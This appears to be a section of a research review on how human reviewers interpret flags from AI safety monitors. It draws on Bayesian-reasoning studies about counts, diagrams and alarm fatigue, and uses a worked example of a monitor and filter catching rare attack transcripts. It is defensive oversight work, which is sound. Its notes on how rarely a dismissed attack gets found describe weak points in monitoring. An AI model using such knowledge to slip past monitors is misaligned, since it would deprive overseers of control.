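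The base rate, 10 in 1,000,000, doesn't appear in that short calculation because the counts of 9 and 10,000 already reflect it. A reviewer can therefore ignore the base rate and still get the right answer. But people who take this shortcut don't necessarily come to understand what the base rate does, as Ayal and Beyth-Marom (2014) point out in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*. If a new model attacked ten times as often, somebody would have to recalculate the counts, which would become about 90 real flags among 10,089.

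Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, stress that a natural frequency has meaning only in relation to the others from the same sample. Suppose testers report that a monitor flagged 90 of 100 synthetic attacks and 10 of 1,000 harmless transcripts. A reviewer who adds these up will conclude that 90 of the 100 flags are real attacks. But this 90%, like precision on a benchmark, depends on how many attacks the testers included, so someone has to rescale the counts to match the rate of attacks in real traffic before reviewers see them.

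### How much counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage started this line of research in 1995 with *How to improve Bayesian reasoning without instruction*. They gave students problems such as Eddy's mammogram question, stated either in counts or in probabilities. According to Ayal and Beyth-Marom, the students got about 50% of answers right with counts and about 20% with probabilities.

Experienced doctors gained even more in a small study that Hoffrage and colleagues describe. The doctors had to estimate the chance that a person with a positive screening test for colon cancer had the disease, which was about 5%. Only 1 of the 24 physicians given percentages got the right answer, and the group's estimates ranged from 1% to 99%. Of another 24 given counts, 16 got it right.

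Later studies found lower success rates. *When, why, and for whom are natural frequency formats most effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) reported early results of a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which covered 30 papers at that point. In the full version, published in 2017, the average success rate was 4% with probabilities and 24% with counts, so about three in four people still failed when given counts, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018).

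Adding a visual aid, such as a drawn tree, table or set of icons, roughly doubles the success rate with counts. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026), a review of the field, reports meta-analytic success rates of 47% for counts with a visual aid and 26% for probabilities with one.

Leaving less arithmetic to the reader also helps. Ayal and Beyth-Marom gave 234 students a mammogram problem in counts and varied which four facts each student saw. Some read that 100 women had tested positive and that 92 of those 100 did not have cancer, so one subtraction gave the answer. Others had to work out the numbers of true and false positives before they could add and compare them. When the question asked for a count, 55% of students succeeded if the problem took one step and 10% if it took four. Most of the drop came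 with the second step, when success fell to 21%. A monitoring dashboard that gives the total number of flags saves the reviewer an addition, and it could easily go further and give the PPV itself.

In experiments by Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, counts helped only if the text was clear. One problem was about a screening test for Down syndrome. In the usual version, "799 out of every 9985 of such women" would test positive. In the improved version, Sirota and colleagues named the group each number referred to and introduced the false positives with the words "In addition to those 12 women", to show that the two numbers should be added. A company could use similar wording: "The monitor flags 9 of the 10 transcripts that contain an attack. In addition to those 9, it flags 10,000 of the 999,990 that do not."

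### What people do wrong with counts

Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave college students a problem in which 100 of 10,000 babies have Down syndrome, 90 of those 100 test positive, and so do 99 of the other 9,900. The right answer is 90 of 189, the share of babies testing positive who have Down syndrome. Many students answered 90%, which is the sensitivity. Others, especially those given counts, answered 90 of 10,000, which divides by all the babies instead of those who tested positive. In the running example, these errors would give 9 in 10, about a thousand times too high, and 9 in 1,000,000, about a hundred times too low.

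Chapman and Liu also used an 11-item test to measure numeracy, meaning skill with basic probability and arithmetic, and divided the students at the middle score. With counts, 27% of the more numerate group solved the medical problem and 31% solved one about drunk driving, compared with 7% and 10% of the less numerate group. Hardly anyone in either group solved them with probabilities, so the more numerate students gained more from counts. *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, a review of what improves Bayesian reasoning, describes the opposite expectation, that the format should matter mostly to less numerate people because numerate people can convert the numbers themselves. But these problems were hard enough that even numerate students almost always failed without counts, and with counts a person still has to pick the right two numbers.

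AI companies probably choose reviewers who are good with numbers, which should raise success rates but doesn't remove the problem. Weber and colleagues tested 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of them training to teach mathematics, and had them write out their calculations. One problem closely resembled interpreting a flag for a rare attack. Of 100,000 people, 10 are addicted to heroin and all 10 have fresh needle marks, as do 190 of the other 99,990. Of the students given counts, 51% correctly answered that 10 of the 200 people with needle marks are addicted, compared with 22% of those given percentages. On a second problem, about car accidents, 22% succeeded with counts and 19% with percentages, so the advantage of counts varied a lot with the problem.

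The students' written work showed that in 49% of the attempts at problems with counts, the student converted the counts into probabilities. Only 9% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 61% of the attempts that kept to the counts. Weber and colleagues blame the conversions on a habit of using a familiar method even when an easier one is available, since German schools teach mostly with probabilities. The students chose their own method, so weaker students might have been more likely to convert. However, the group with the strongest mathematical training was no more likely to calculate with counts, even though it got 50% of its answers right, against 21% for the rest. This suggests that habit was a large part of why students converted. An engineer who has learned Bayes' rule as a formula may well have the same habit.

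### Adapted minds or visible sets?

Researchers disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that human minds developed in a world where people met events one at a time and could keep a tally. Percentages are a recent invention, so a mind that handles tallies well may fail with them. Fenwick and colleagues call this the ecological rationality account. On the nested sets account, counts help because they make it easy to see which groups lie inside others. For example, the 9 flagged attacks are among both the 10 attacks and the 10,009 flags. Anything else that made this equally clear should then help as much.

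Ayal and Beyth-Marom report that in an experiment by Lewis and Keren (1999), 30% of participants solved a problem with natural frequencies, while only 4% solved it with normalised ones. So counts as such don't help, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage never said that they did. Normalised frequencies don't result from keeping a tally, and they leave the calculation as long as percentages do. Both accounts therefore predict this result, so it doesn't decide between them.

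Experiments that show the groups clearly without using counts are more informative. Girotto and Gonzalez stated problems as chances, such as "6 chances out of 100" that one person has a disease, and arranged them so that readers could see how each group fit inside another. Sirota and colleagues cite this work as evidence that chances can help as much as counts. But some readers may take chances for counts anyway. Chapman and Liu describe a study by Brase in which a sizeable minority did so and were right more often than the others.

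A training study by Sirota, Kostovičová and Vallée-Tourangeau largely avoids this difficulty because it compared the two wordings directly. According to Fenwick and colleagues, students learned with problems worded either as chances or as frequencies, and afterwards they got 64–74% of their answers right. The data favoured the hypothesis that the wordings made no difference over the hypothesis that they made some difference by a factor of five. If counts had a special status, the students who trained with them should have done better.

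The two accounts also differ on who should benefit from counts. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, reasoned that deliberate thinking should matter little if counts work through an automatic, evolved process, but should matter more if people have to work out which group lies inside which, because that takes effort. They found that differences in how people think do predict success. Chapman and Liu's numeracy results also favor the nested-sets account. Defenders of the ecological account reply that a written problem is still very different from real experience, and that numerate people are better at imagining the cases it describes.

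The evidence on the whole favours the nested sets account. But the accounts overlap more than the dispute suggests, since Gigerenzer and Hoffrage say their 1995 paper already included both the shorter calculation and the relations between groups. The question matters to a company mainly because the nested sets account leaves more freedom in designing a display. On that account, a diagram or a well-organised table should help even if it contains percentages.

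### When the question is in another format

Reviewers may see one kind of number and need another. Ayal and Beyth-Marom tested this with a problem much like AI monitoring, in which an insurance company uses a device to detect fraudulent claims. Of 1,000 claims, 75 are fraudulent. The device flags 200 claims, including 50 of the fraudulent ones, so a flag is right one time in four. The researchers gave 166 students the data as counts or as percentages and asked for either a count or a percentage. These were the success rates:

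| | Question asks for a count | Question asks for a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Data in counts | 37% | 20% |
| Data in percentages | 10% | 33% |

Matching the format of the data to the format of the question mattered more here than using counts. Students also answered faster when the formats matched, averaging about 71 seconds instead of 95. Percentages did well partly because this problem needed only one step. It stated that 75% of flagged claims were valid, so students only had to subtract 75 from 100 to get 25.

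Counts can also be hard to apply to a group of a different size. In another experiment with 92 students, the data described 100 women with positive results. Of the students asked how many women in a new group of 100 would have cancer, 61% answered correctly. When the new group had 25 women, only 35% did. Students who had to give a percentage did about equally well with both group sizes. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only 20 to 27 students, but a review team could have the same difficulty. A reviewer who knows that 8 of 108 queued cases are attacks, and who has 50 cases to read this week, must still work out that about 4 of them should be attacks. With a percentage, this takes a single multiplication. A display could give both, or update the counts to match the reviewer's own queue.

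### Two tests in a row

A reviewer usually sees a flag only after a filter has also kept it, so the reviewer is interpreting two positive results. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) tested this situation in a preregistered trial, with hypotheses and methods published beforehand. In the trial, 167 medical students in Berlin and 162 psychology students in Konstanz each solved the same problem in two formats, in random order. In the version with counts, 10 of 1,000 people have a virus, and 8 of those 10 test positive, as do 95 of the other 990. In the other version, the odds of infection are 10 to 990, and a positive test multiplies them by eight, the test's likelihood ratio.

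For one positive test, the answer is 8 of 103 in counts, or 80 to 990 in odds. 36.2% of participants answered correctly with counts, compared with 21.6% with odds. The advantage of counts was clear for the medical students but not for the psychology students.

Unlike with one test, participants did better with odds than with counts when there were two positive tests, though only 10.6% solved the problem with odds and 4.9% with counts. With odds, they only have to multiply by eight again, which gives 640 to 990. With counts, they have to work out that the test catches 80% of infected people and wrongly flags 9.6% of the others, then apply those rates to the 8 infected and 95 uninfected people who tested positive the first time. About 6 of the 15 people who test positive again are infected. The most common mistake in both formats was to repeat the answer for a single test. Of the 119 people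 who had solved the one-test problem with counts, 12 also solved the two-test problem, compared with 29 of 71 with odds.

Those success rates are very low for the situation reviewers are in, but they are less discouraging because a frequent error with odds hardly matters when attacks are rare. Participants often got the second number wrong, for example giving 80 to 920 instead of 80 to 990. In the running example, the odds after the monitor and the filter are 8,100 to 99,999, which is a probability of 7.5%. A reviewer who misread the odds as a fraction would get 8.1%, a difference too small to change any sensible decision.

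The other is that Schulz and colleagues described only the first test in counts. Hoffrage and colleagues had earlier given people the counts for both tests. In their problem, 100 of 10,000 women have breast cancer. Of those 100, 80 have a positive mammogram, and 76 of the 80 also have a positive ultrasound. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 have a positive mammogram, and 38 of the 950 also have a positive ultrasound. So 76 of the 114 women with two positive results have cancer, or two in three. With counts, 38% of the medical students got this right, compared with 6% with percentages.

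This was one of four problems that 64 students worked on. Another added an unclear test result, one had two possible diseases, and one had three tests. The average success rate was 7% with percentages and 45% with counts, and three tests were no harder than two. The number of counts does grow quickly if every combination of results matters. Hoffrage and colleagues calculate that ten yes-or-no tests would need 2,048 of them. A monitoring system avoids this, because only transcripts that pass one stage go on to the next. Each stage adds just two counts:

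- The monitor flags 9 of the 10 attacks, and the filter keeps 8 of those 9.
- The monitor flags 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless transcripts, and the filter keeps 100 of those 10,000.

The reviewer then needs only two counts, the 8 true flags and the 108 flags that survived the filter. If engineers get these counts by running the filter on the monitor's actual flags, the counts also reflect any mistakes the two stages share. If 1,000 false flags survived instead of 100, the reviewer would see 8 of 1,008.

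### Teaching people to convert

A company could teach reviewers to convert percentages into counts instead of supplying the counts. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) compared these two options in a study of 577 fifth-year medical students. Each student solved one problem in percentages and one in counts, took a one-hour class, and solved both again. The class taught them to turn percentages into counts on a branching diagram and read the answer from it.

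| | Before the class | After the class |
|---|---|---|
| Problem in percentages | 36% right | 64% right |
| Problem in counts | 68% right | 89% right |

Untrained students given counts did about as well as trained students given percentages. Supplying counts takes much less work than teaching every reviewer to produce them, because software can convert the monitor's figures once for everyone. The class still added about 20 points for students who already had counts, so a company that can spare an hour should probably provide both the counts and the class.

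The experiment had no control group, and students saw the same two problems twice within about an hour, so some of the gain may come from practice. The two problems also differed in more than format. The problem that used counts asked how likely a man in a small town was to be in a choir, and exactly half of the town's 1,000 people were in it. A person who ignores a base rate of one half still gets the right answer, so the gap between the formats may be partly due to that problem being easier.

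Earlier studies suggested that people remember counts better than a formula. *Teaching Bayesian reasoning in less than two hours* (Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, 2001) compared computer tutorials in the two methods, and Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage later compared the methods in a medical school classroom. *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students' estimation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial that assigned 231 students at two South Korean medical schools to a 15-minute video on either drawing trees of counts or using the formula. The table gives the share of right answers in all three studies.

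| Training | Before | Right after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, counts | 10% | 90% | 90% after five weeks |
| Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, formula | 0% | about 65% | about 20% after five weeks |
| Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage, counts | 1% | no figure | 47% after two months |
| Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage, formula | 3% | no figure | 16% after two months |
| Kim and colleagues, counts | 69% | 87% | 72% after one month |
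| Kim and colleagues, formula | 69% | 86% | 68% after one month |

In the Korean trial, students did equally well with the two methods, and after a month both groups' scores had fallen almost to their starting level. The students began with unusually high scores, perhaps because the questions were multiple choice and about 60% of the students had already taken a class on the subject. The formula video used a table of counts to explain where the formula comes from, which made the two methods more alike than in the earlier studies.

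Students with no earlier training did gain more from counts. A month later, those who had watched the video on trees answered 75% of problems correctly, compared with 59% for those who had watched the one on the formula. The tree group also did better on problems outside medicine, scoring 83% against 66%. Kim and colleagues planned the comparison by earlier training only after registering the trial, and fewer than 100 students had no such training, so the result needs repeating. But it fits what Weber and colleagues saw. Of the students who watched the video on trees, 50% of those without earlier training drew the trees they had just learned about, compared with 28% of those with it.

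Motivation may matter as much as method. Fenwick and colleagues report that people who had learned the formula kept their success rate at about 70% when Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer rewarded them, and some said they had practised to earn the bonus. Members of a review team could get similar practice by using the method every week. If they don't, the Korean results suggest repeating the training within a month or so.

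Teaching people to use counts, and giving them the counts, also helps with harder problems. Hoffrage and colleagues gave 78 medical students two pages of instructions on a problem with one test, then asked them to solve problems with an unclear test result and problems with two tests. The two-test problem was solved by 22% of students who had learned the formula, 40% of those who had learned to convert percentages to counts, and 81% of those whose instructions and problem both used counts. A short written guide to the simple case could therefore help reviewers who work with a monitor and a filter, if the company supplies the counts for both stages.

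### From a worksheet to a day of review

In nearly all of these experiments, success meant writing one correct estimate on a worksheet. Most researchers scored answers strictly. Hoffrage and colleagues, for example, accepted only the exact figure or one rounded to the next full percentage point. If the correct answer is 7.5%, an estimate of 10% would be nearly as useful to a reviewer, while 80% could waste months of investigation, yet strict scoring marks both as equally wrong. If counts bring wrong answers closer to the truth, the success rates may understate how much counts help, but these figures don't show whether that happens.

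Calculating an answer is also slow. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, the median time was over four and a half minutes per problem for text in either format. Reviewers won't do that calculation for each flag. They are more likely to learn the figure once and rely on a rough memory of it for the rest of the day. A test with one or two problems can't show how well they would remember it by the fiftieth transcript.

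Asking reviewers which format they like is an unreliable way to choose one. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, people did much better with counts but rated them only slightly more useful than percentages. Schulz and colleagues' participants found counts far easier to understand, yet did worse with them when there were two tests. They also rated the same test as more accurate when they saw its results as likelihood ratios. This could matter for a monitor, because "a flag multiplies the odds by 90" sounds much more impressive than 9 real flags among 10,009.

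The worksheets also supplied the base rate as a fact. Weber and colleagues distinguish observed counts from expected counts, and a company's figures would be expected counts. The 10 attacks in 1,000,000 transcripts are an assumption, and the 9 comes from tests with synthetic attacks. Readers can easily mistake these whole numbers for a record of what happened. A company could label them as estimates and show a second set for a base rate ten times higher or lower.

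The reviewer also has to adjust the 7.5% after reading the transcript. This is much like the two-test problem, which at most about one in ten participants solved in Schulz and colleagues' trial. The reviewer's task is harder because no one can tell them how much more common a suspicious command is in attacks than in ordinary work.

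## Icon arrays and other diagrams

People given counts often still get the answer wrong because they divide the wrong two numbers. A diagram can help by showing which cases belong to which group. The evidence that diagrams improve on counts alone is mixed but mostly positive. Icon arrays, the best-known kind, are hard to use when attacks are as rare as 1 in 100,000.

### The same flags in three diagrams

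An icon array is a grid of small symbols, one per case, with a different colour or fill for each kind of case. This one shows the reviewer's queue in the running example, with a filled square for each of the 8 attacks and an empty one for each of the 100 harmless transcripts:

```
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
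□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
```

The array lets a reviewer see without arithmetic that most of the queue is harmless, but it doesn't show how these transcripts reached the queue or how many others there were.

A frequency tree starts with all the cases and splits them into smaller and smaller groups, with a count for each:

- 1,000,000 transcripts
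  - 10 attacks
    - the monitor flags 9
      - the filter keeps **8**
      - the filter drops 1
    - the monitor misses 1
  - 999,990 harmless transcripts
    - the monitor flags 10,000
      - the filter keeps **100**
      - the filter drops 9,900
    - the monitor leaves 989,990 unflagged

The tree makes it easy to follow what each stage removes. But the 8 attacks and the 100 false alarms are on different branches, so the reader has to find both and add them.

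A 2 by 2 table does that addition:

| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the queue | 8 | 100 | 108 |
| Not in the queue | 2 | 999,890 | 999,892 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The top row gives the PPV, 8 of 108, and the first column gives the share of attacks that reach a reviewer, 8 of 10, which makes the two harder to confuse. Because the table combines the monitor and the filter into one test, it can't show which of them missed the other two attacks.

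### Evidence that diagrams help

In *Visual representation of statistical information improves diagnostic inferences*, Garcia-Retamero and Hoffrage (2013) gave 81 doctors and 81 patients three problems about medical tests. Half saw only numbers, and the other half also saw a visual aid. The visual aid improved accuracy even for people who were given counts. Doctors did better than patients, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for numerical skill.

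*Visual aids improve diagnostic inferences and metacognitive judgment calibration* (Garcia-Retamero, Cokely and Hoffrage, 2015) used the same method with 108 patients at Spanish hospitals, all of whom got counts. Those who also saw a grid of squares representing 10,000 people answered 55% of the problems correctly, compared with 32% for the others. The grid also reduced overconfidence. Both groups thought they had solved about 72% of the problems, an overestimate of about 17 percentage points for those with the grid and about 40 for those without it.

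Most of the gain came from patients with weak numerical skills, and the grid made only a small difference to the rest. *Communicating health risks with visual aids*, a review by Garcia-Retamero and Cokely (2013), adds that people need some ability to read graphs to benefit, since those who were weak at both numbers and graphs did not. Reviewers at AI companies are probably good at both, so they may have little to gain.

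But people with strong academic backgrounds can gain a lot from diagrams when the problem is harder. In *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*, Binder, Krauss and colleagues (2018) tested 190 medical students on problems with two positive results in a row, like those a reviewer faces. In one problem, 100 of 1,000,000 low-risk people have HIV, and all 100 test positive twice. The first test is also positive for 4,000 uninfected people, and the second for 4 of those 4,000, so 100 of the 104 people with two positive results are infected. Students got 15% of answers right when they had the counts only as text, and 47% when they had a frequency tree, with or without the text. Trees labelled with probabilities raised the success rate only from 3% to 6%.

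In a second study with 198 other students, Binder and colleagues highlighted the two branches the question was about, and success rose to 67%. When they instead removed all the other branches, success stayed at 47%. They suggest the cut-down tree didn't help because it no longer showed the whole situation.

The choice between a tree and a table seems to matter less. In *Explaining computation of predictive values*, Steckelberg, Balgenorth and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 184 students with no statistical training to a written tutorial on one or the other. During the session, 59% of the tree group and 58% of the table group solved at least four of five problems. Among those who came back four weeks later and worked without the instructions, only 26% of the tree group and 27% of the table group solved that many.

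At that follow-up, students filled in the diagram correctly in about two thirds of the problems, but used the correct calculation in only about a fifth. Their most common mistake was to divide the number of people with the disease by the number of positive results. A reviewer who did this with the monitor's figures would divide 10 by 10,009 and get 0.1%, which is close enough to the correct 0.09%. The next most common mistake was to calculate the sensitivity, which would give 90%. Since choosing the numbers was the hard part, a monitoring display should highlight the 8 and the 100, as Binder and colleagues did with their branches.

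### Studies that found little or no gain

In *Assessing the Effect of Visualizations on Bayesian Reasoning Through Crowdsourcing*, Micallef, Dragicevic and Fekete (2012) recruited 168 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person solved three problems stated in counts, including the mammogram and cab problems. One group of 24 saw only text, while six other groups of 24 also saw a grid of dots, overlapping circles or a combination of the two. The diagrams did not measurably change how far people's answers were from the correct ones.

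The diagrams may still have helped a little. People gave exactly the right answer 6% of the time with text alone and about 13% of the time on average with a diagram. But only about 4 of the text group's 72 answers were exactly right, so the study was too small to show whether the difference was real.

Micallef and colleagues also review earlier experiments, which had conflicting results. Cosmides and Tooby found that adding a grid to counts did not improve results. Brase got somewhat better results with a grid but not with overlapping circles. Sloman and colleagues found a large gain from circles, from 20% to 48%, but their problems used probabilities rather than counts, so their participants had more to gain from a picture of the groups.

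*Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (Bancilhon, Wright and colleagues, 2023) found that an icon array made errors smaller but did not clearly produce more exact answers. Of the 170 people who solved one problem without distraction, 32% were exactly right with text alone, 43% with an array alone and 49% with both, differences that could be due to chance. The median error was a factor of about 1.7 with text, 1.25 with the array and 1.05 with both, and the differences in error size were too large to be due to chance. Counting only exact answers therefore hides some of the benefit. The array helped mainly people with low working memory, who can keep less information in mind at once.

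The table shows the share of exactly correct answers when everyone had counts.

| Study and diagram | Text only | Text and diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmides and Tooby, grid | 76% | 76% |
| Brase, grid | 35% | 48% |
| Brase, overlapping circles | 35% | 35% |
| Micallef and colleagues, average of six diagrams | 6% | 13% |
| Bancilhon and colleagues, icon array | 32% | 49% |
| Garcia-Retamero and colleagues, grid | 32% | 55% |
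| Binder and colleagues, tree for two tests | 15% | 48% |

No single difference between the studies explains all of these results. Cosmides and Tooby's participants did so well with text that a grid could not improve their results as much. Effort probably matters too, because the patients and medical students worked on paper for researchers they had met, while Micallef and colleagues paid anonymous workers $1 for about 25 minutes. The kind of diagram also matters. A frequency tree prints the counts the reader needs, whereas overlapping circles leave the reader to judge areas or go back to the text.

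In a second experiment, Micallef and colleagues found that diagrams worked better when the text contained no numbers. They suggest that a rough visual estimate can be more accurate than an error-prone calculation. But Bancilhon and colleagues' participants did at least as well with text and an icon array as with the array alone, so a company probably doesn't need to hide the numbers. Gaissmaier, Tiede and Garcia-Retamero (2023), in *The Lure of Beauty*, found that people choose between such displays largely by how attractive they are, so testing a few displays on the company's own reviewers would be better than asking which they like.

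### Handling the cases

Moving the cases around by hand can help more than looking at a picture of them. In *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Vallée-Tourangeau, Abadie and Vallée-Tourangeau gave people problems about groups of 20. In one problem, 12 of 20 pupils watch too much television. Six of those 12 wear glasses, as do 2 of the other 8. Half the participants also got a shuffled pack of 20 cards, one for each pupil, with a television or a bicycle on one side and a child with or without glasses on the other.

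When the problems used counts, people with cards solved 73% of them, compared with 52% for people with only pencil and paper. When the problems used percentages, the figures were 57% and 9%. Part of that second gap probably arose because the cards turned the percentages back into countable cases. But across their five experiments, Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues found that people who spent time rearranging the cards benefited more than those who mostly pointed at them.

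On-screen versions have been less successful. In *Does Interaction Improve Bayesian Reasoning with Visualization?*, Mosca, Ottley and Chang (2021) added checkboxes to an icon array so that people could hide the groups they didn't need. Of the 246 people who had the checkboxes, 53% answered correctly, compared with 57% of the 226 who saw a fixed array. A second experiment, with 1,980 people, tested two kinds of checkbox, labels that people could drag onto the array, text that highlighted groups when the mouse passed over it, and pop-up descriptions. None of these improved accuracy, and the highlighting made people with good spatial skills less accurate.

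One likely reason is that people often ignored the controls. In the first experiment, only 43% of the people given checkboxes used them. Those who did were right 70% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest, but they may simply have been trying harder. In the card experiments, by contrast, a researcher sat with each participant and told them to arrange the cards.

Two earlier studies that Mosca and colleagues describe also conflict. Tsai and colleagues found that a grid with checkboxes beat text with probabilities, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the checkboxes from that of the grid. Khan and colleagues found that an interactive tree diagram did worse than a fixed version of the same diagram.

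Cards seem more useful to a company for training reviewers than for daily review. A new reviewer could sort 108 cards summarising past cases, 8 of them attacks, by whether each case was a real attack and what triggered the flag. But the cards in these experiments described fairly common conditions, with base rates between 20% and 75%, and no pack of manageable size could show a rate of 10 attacks in a million transcripts.

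### Showing a million transcripts

Icon arrays also work poorly when attacks are this rare. A standard high-definition screen has about two million pixels, so an array of 1,000,000 transcripts would have two pixels for each transcript and 20 for all 10 attacks. At that rate, the patients' grid of 10,000 squares would contain, on average, a tenth of an attack.

A larger group solves this problem for diagrams that print numbers. In *Understanding test accuracy research*, Whiting and Davenport (2018) designed a flow diagram that shows what would happen if 1,000 people took a medical test. They recommend a larger group when the condition is very rare, because people understand very small numbers poorly. In the running example, the group would need 100,000 transcripts to include one whole attack, and 1,000,000 to show that the monitor misses one attack in ten.

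A frequency tree can show any of these numbers. Binder and colleagues chose trees partly for this reason, since an icon array needs 1,000 symbols to show even a 0.1% base rate. But in a tree, "10" and "999,990" take up about the same space, so the reader doesn't see how different they are.

A diagram can also magnify one part at a time. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues mention risk scales with a drawn magnifying lens as a good way to show small numbers. A monitoring display could start with a bar for all 1,000,000 transcripts and mark the 1% that the monitor flagged. That section would open into a grid about the size of the one the patients used, with 10,009 squares, 9 of them filled. About 1% of that grid would then open into the 108 icons of the reviewer's queue.

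If the display shows only the last step, the reviewer sees the right PPV but not the base rate behind it. One argument for such a display is that *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication* (2023) recommends giving people figures that start from the test result, which here would be 8 attacks among 108 queued cases, rather than figures that start from the condition. But a reviewer who sees only that figure might think it is a fixed property of the monitor and filter, and would not see the two attacks that never reached the queue.

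Cropping the array to show only the attacks would be much worse. An array of the 10 attacks with 9 filled in correctly shows the monitor's sensitivity, but it looks like a 90% chance that a flag is real. People are prone to denominator neglect: they notice how often something happened but ignore how many chances it had to happen. Garcia-Retamero and Cokely give the example of a drug trial in which 5 of 100 treated patients and 80 of 800 untreated patients die. Someone who compares only the 5 with the 80 will think the drug works far better than it does. Icon arrays reduce this error by showing everyone in both groups, so they lose that benefit if the designer leaves out cases that belong in the denominator.

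The icon array of the queue might work well beside a tree diagram of the full million, with the branches for the 8 and the 100 highlighted. Reviewers could then see the proportion at a glance and use the tree to trace where it came from.

### When the base rate changes

The array of 108 icons also goes out of date when the attack rate changes. If a new model attacked ten times as often, 1,000,000 transcripts would produce a queue of about 181 flagged transcripts, including 81 attacks, and the PPV would rise from 7.5% to 45%. If attacks became ten times rarer, the PPV would fall to 0.8%, but the queue would shrink only from 108 to about 101, so a reviewer could hardly notice the change from the amount of work.

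*Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* (Steib, Krauss and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people know how the PPV changes when other figures change. Its participants, 229 students training to teach mathematics, were given a problem about breath tests for drunk drivers and another about mammograms. Each problem came with a diagram containing both probabilities and counts. The students first calculated the PPV, and 45% of their answers were correct. They then had to show whether it would rise, fall or stay the same if one of the figures changed.

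The students chose the right direction 64% of the time, when guessing would have given 33%. They were right 68% of the time for changes in the base rate and 71% for changes in sensitivity, but only 53% for changes in the false positive rate. On changes in the false positive rate, students who had failed the earlier calculation did little better than guessing, with 35% to 43% right, while those who had solved it got 67% to 70% right. The false positive rate changes whenever engineers adjust the filter. If they halved the number of false alarms it passes, the PPV of the reviewer's queue would rise from 7.5% to about 14%.

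Even the better results are less reassuring for rare attacks, because Steib and colleagues scored only the direction of the change. A reviewer may know that PPV falls when attacks are rarer and still not realise how far it falls. The breath-test problem also involved a much more common condition than a rare attack, since 10% of drivers were drunk.

Whiting and Davenport warn that the counts in their diagram apply only to the base rate it assumes, and suggest an online version that updates the counts when readers choose a different base rate. Mosca and colleagues' results don't rule out that this would help, because the controls they tested only hid or highlighted information that was already there. But most people in their study didn't use the checkboxes, so it would be safer for the software to redraw the diagram whenever the company revises its estimate of the base rate.

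## Alarm fatigue: how repeated false alarms change the response

A reviewer who has worked through a few hundred flags knows that most of them are false. People who learn this about an alarm tend to answer it more slowly, or not at all. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the desensitisation of clinicians by numerous alarms, many of them false or irrelevant to the patient's care.

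"Alarm fatigue" covers several things. In the cry-wolf effect, people stop believing an alarm because it has so often been false. In overload, they may believe every alarm but have too many to answer. Discounting an alarm can also be reasonable. If an alarm is right only once in a hundred times, it is weak evidence, and someone busy with important work may be right to finish that work before responding. All three lead to a late response or none, so they look the same from outside. But extra staff would relieve overload without restoring belief in the alarm, and reasonable discounting may need no remedy.

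Overload is probably a small problem so far for people who review flags from AI monitors. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 trajectories a week, while Drew and colleagues counted 187 audible alarms per intensive-care bed per day. But whether reviewers come to distrust and discount flags depends on the share that are false, which can be high even when there are few flags.

### Compliance and reliance

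*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) separates two responses to a warning system, a distinction Meyer had suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). Compliance is acting as if there is a danger when the alarm sounds, and reliance is acting as if there is none when the alarm is silent. In principle, compliance should depend on the PPV, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct. In practice, the two affect each other. Experiments have found that false alarms reduce compliance and often reliance, while missed events mainly reduce reliance.

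In the running example, the monitor does not flag 989,991 transcripts, and only one of them contains an attack. This record does not by itself justify relying completely on the monitor, because attacks are so rare that a monitor that never flagged anything would be right about unflagged transcripts almost as often.

A control room operator who distrusts an alarm can watch the instruments instead. A reviewer who sees only flagged transcripts has no similar alternative, because the company has already decided to treat unflagged transcripts as safe. Reading unflagged transcripts at random would hardly help, since a sample of 1,000 would have about a 0.1% chance of including a given missed attack. So if the reviewer dismisses a real flag, probably no one else will find the attack.

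### Answering alarms in proportion

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* is the book usually cited for the cry-wolf effect. Later researchers credit it with the observation that people may stop responding altogether when false alarms are very frequent.

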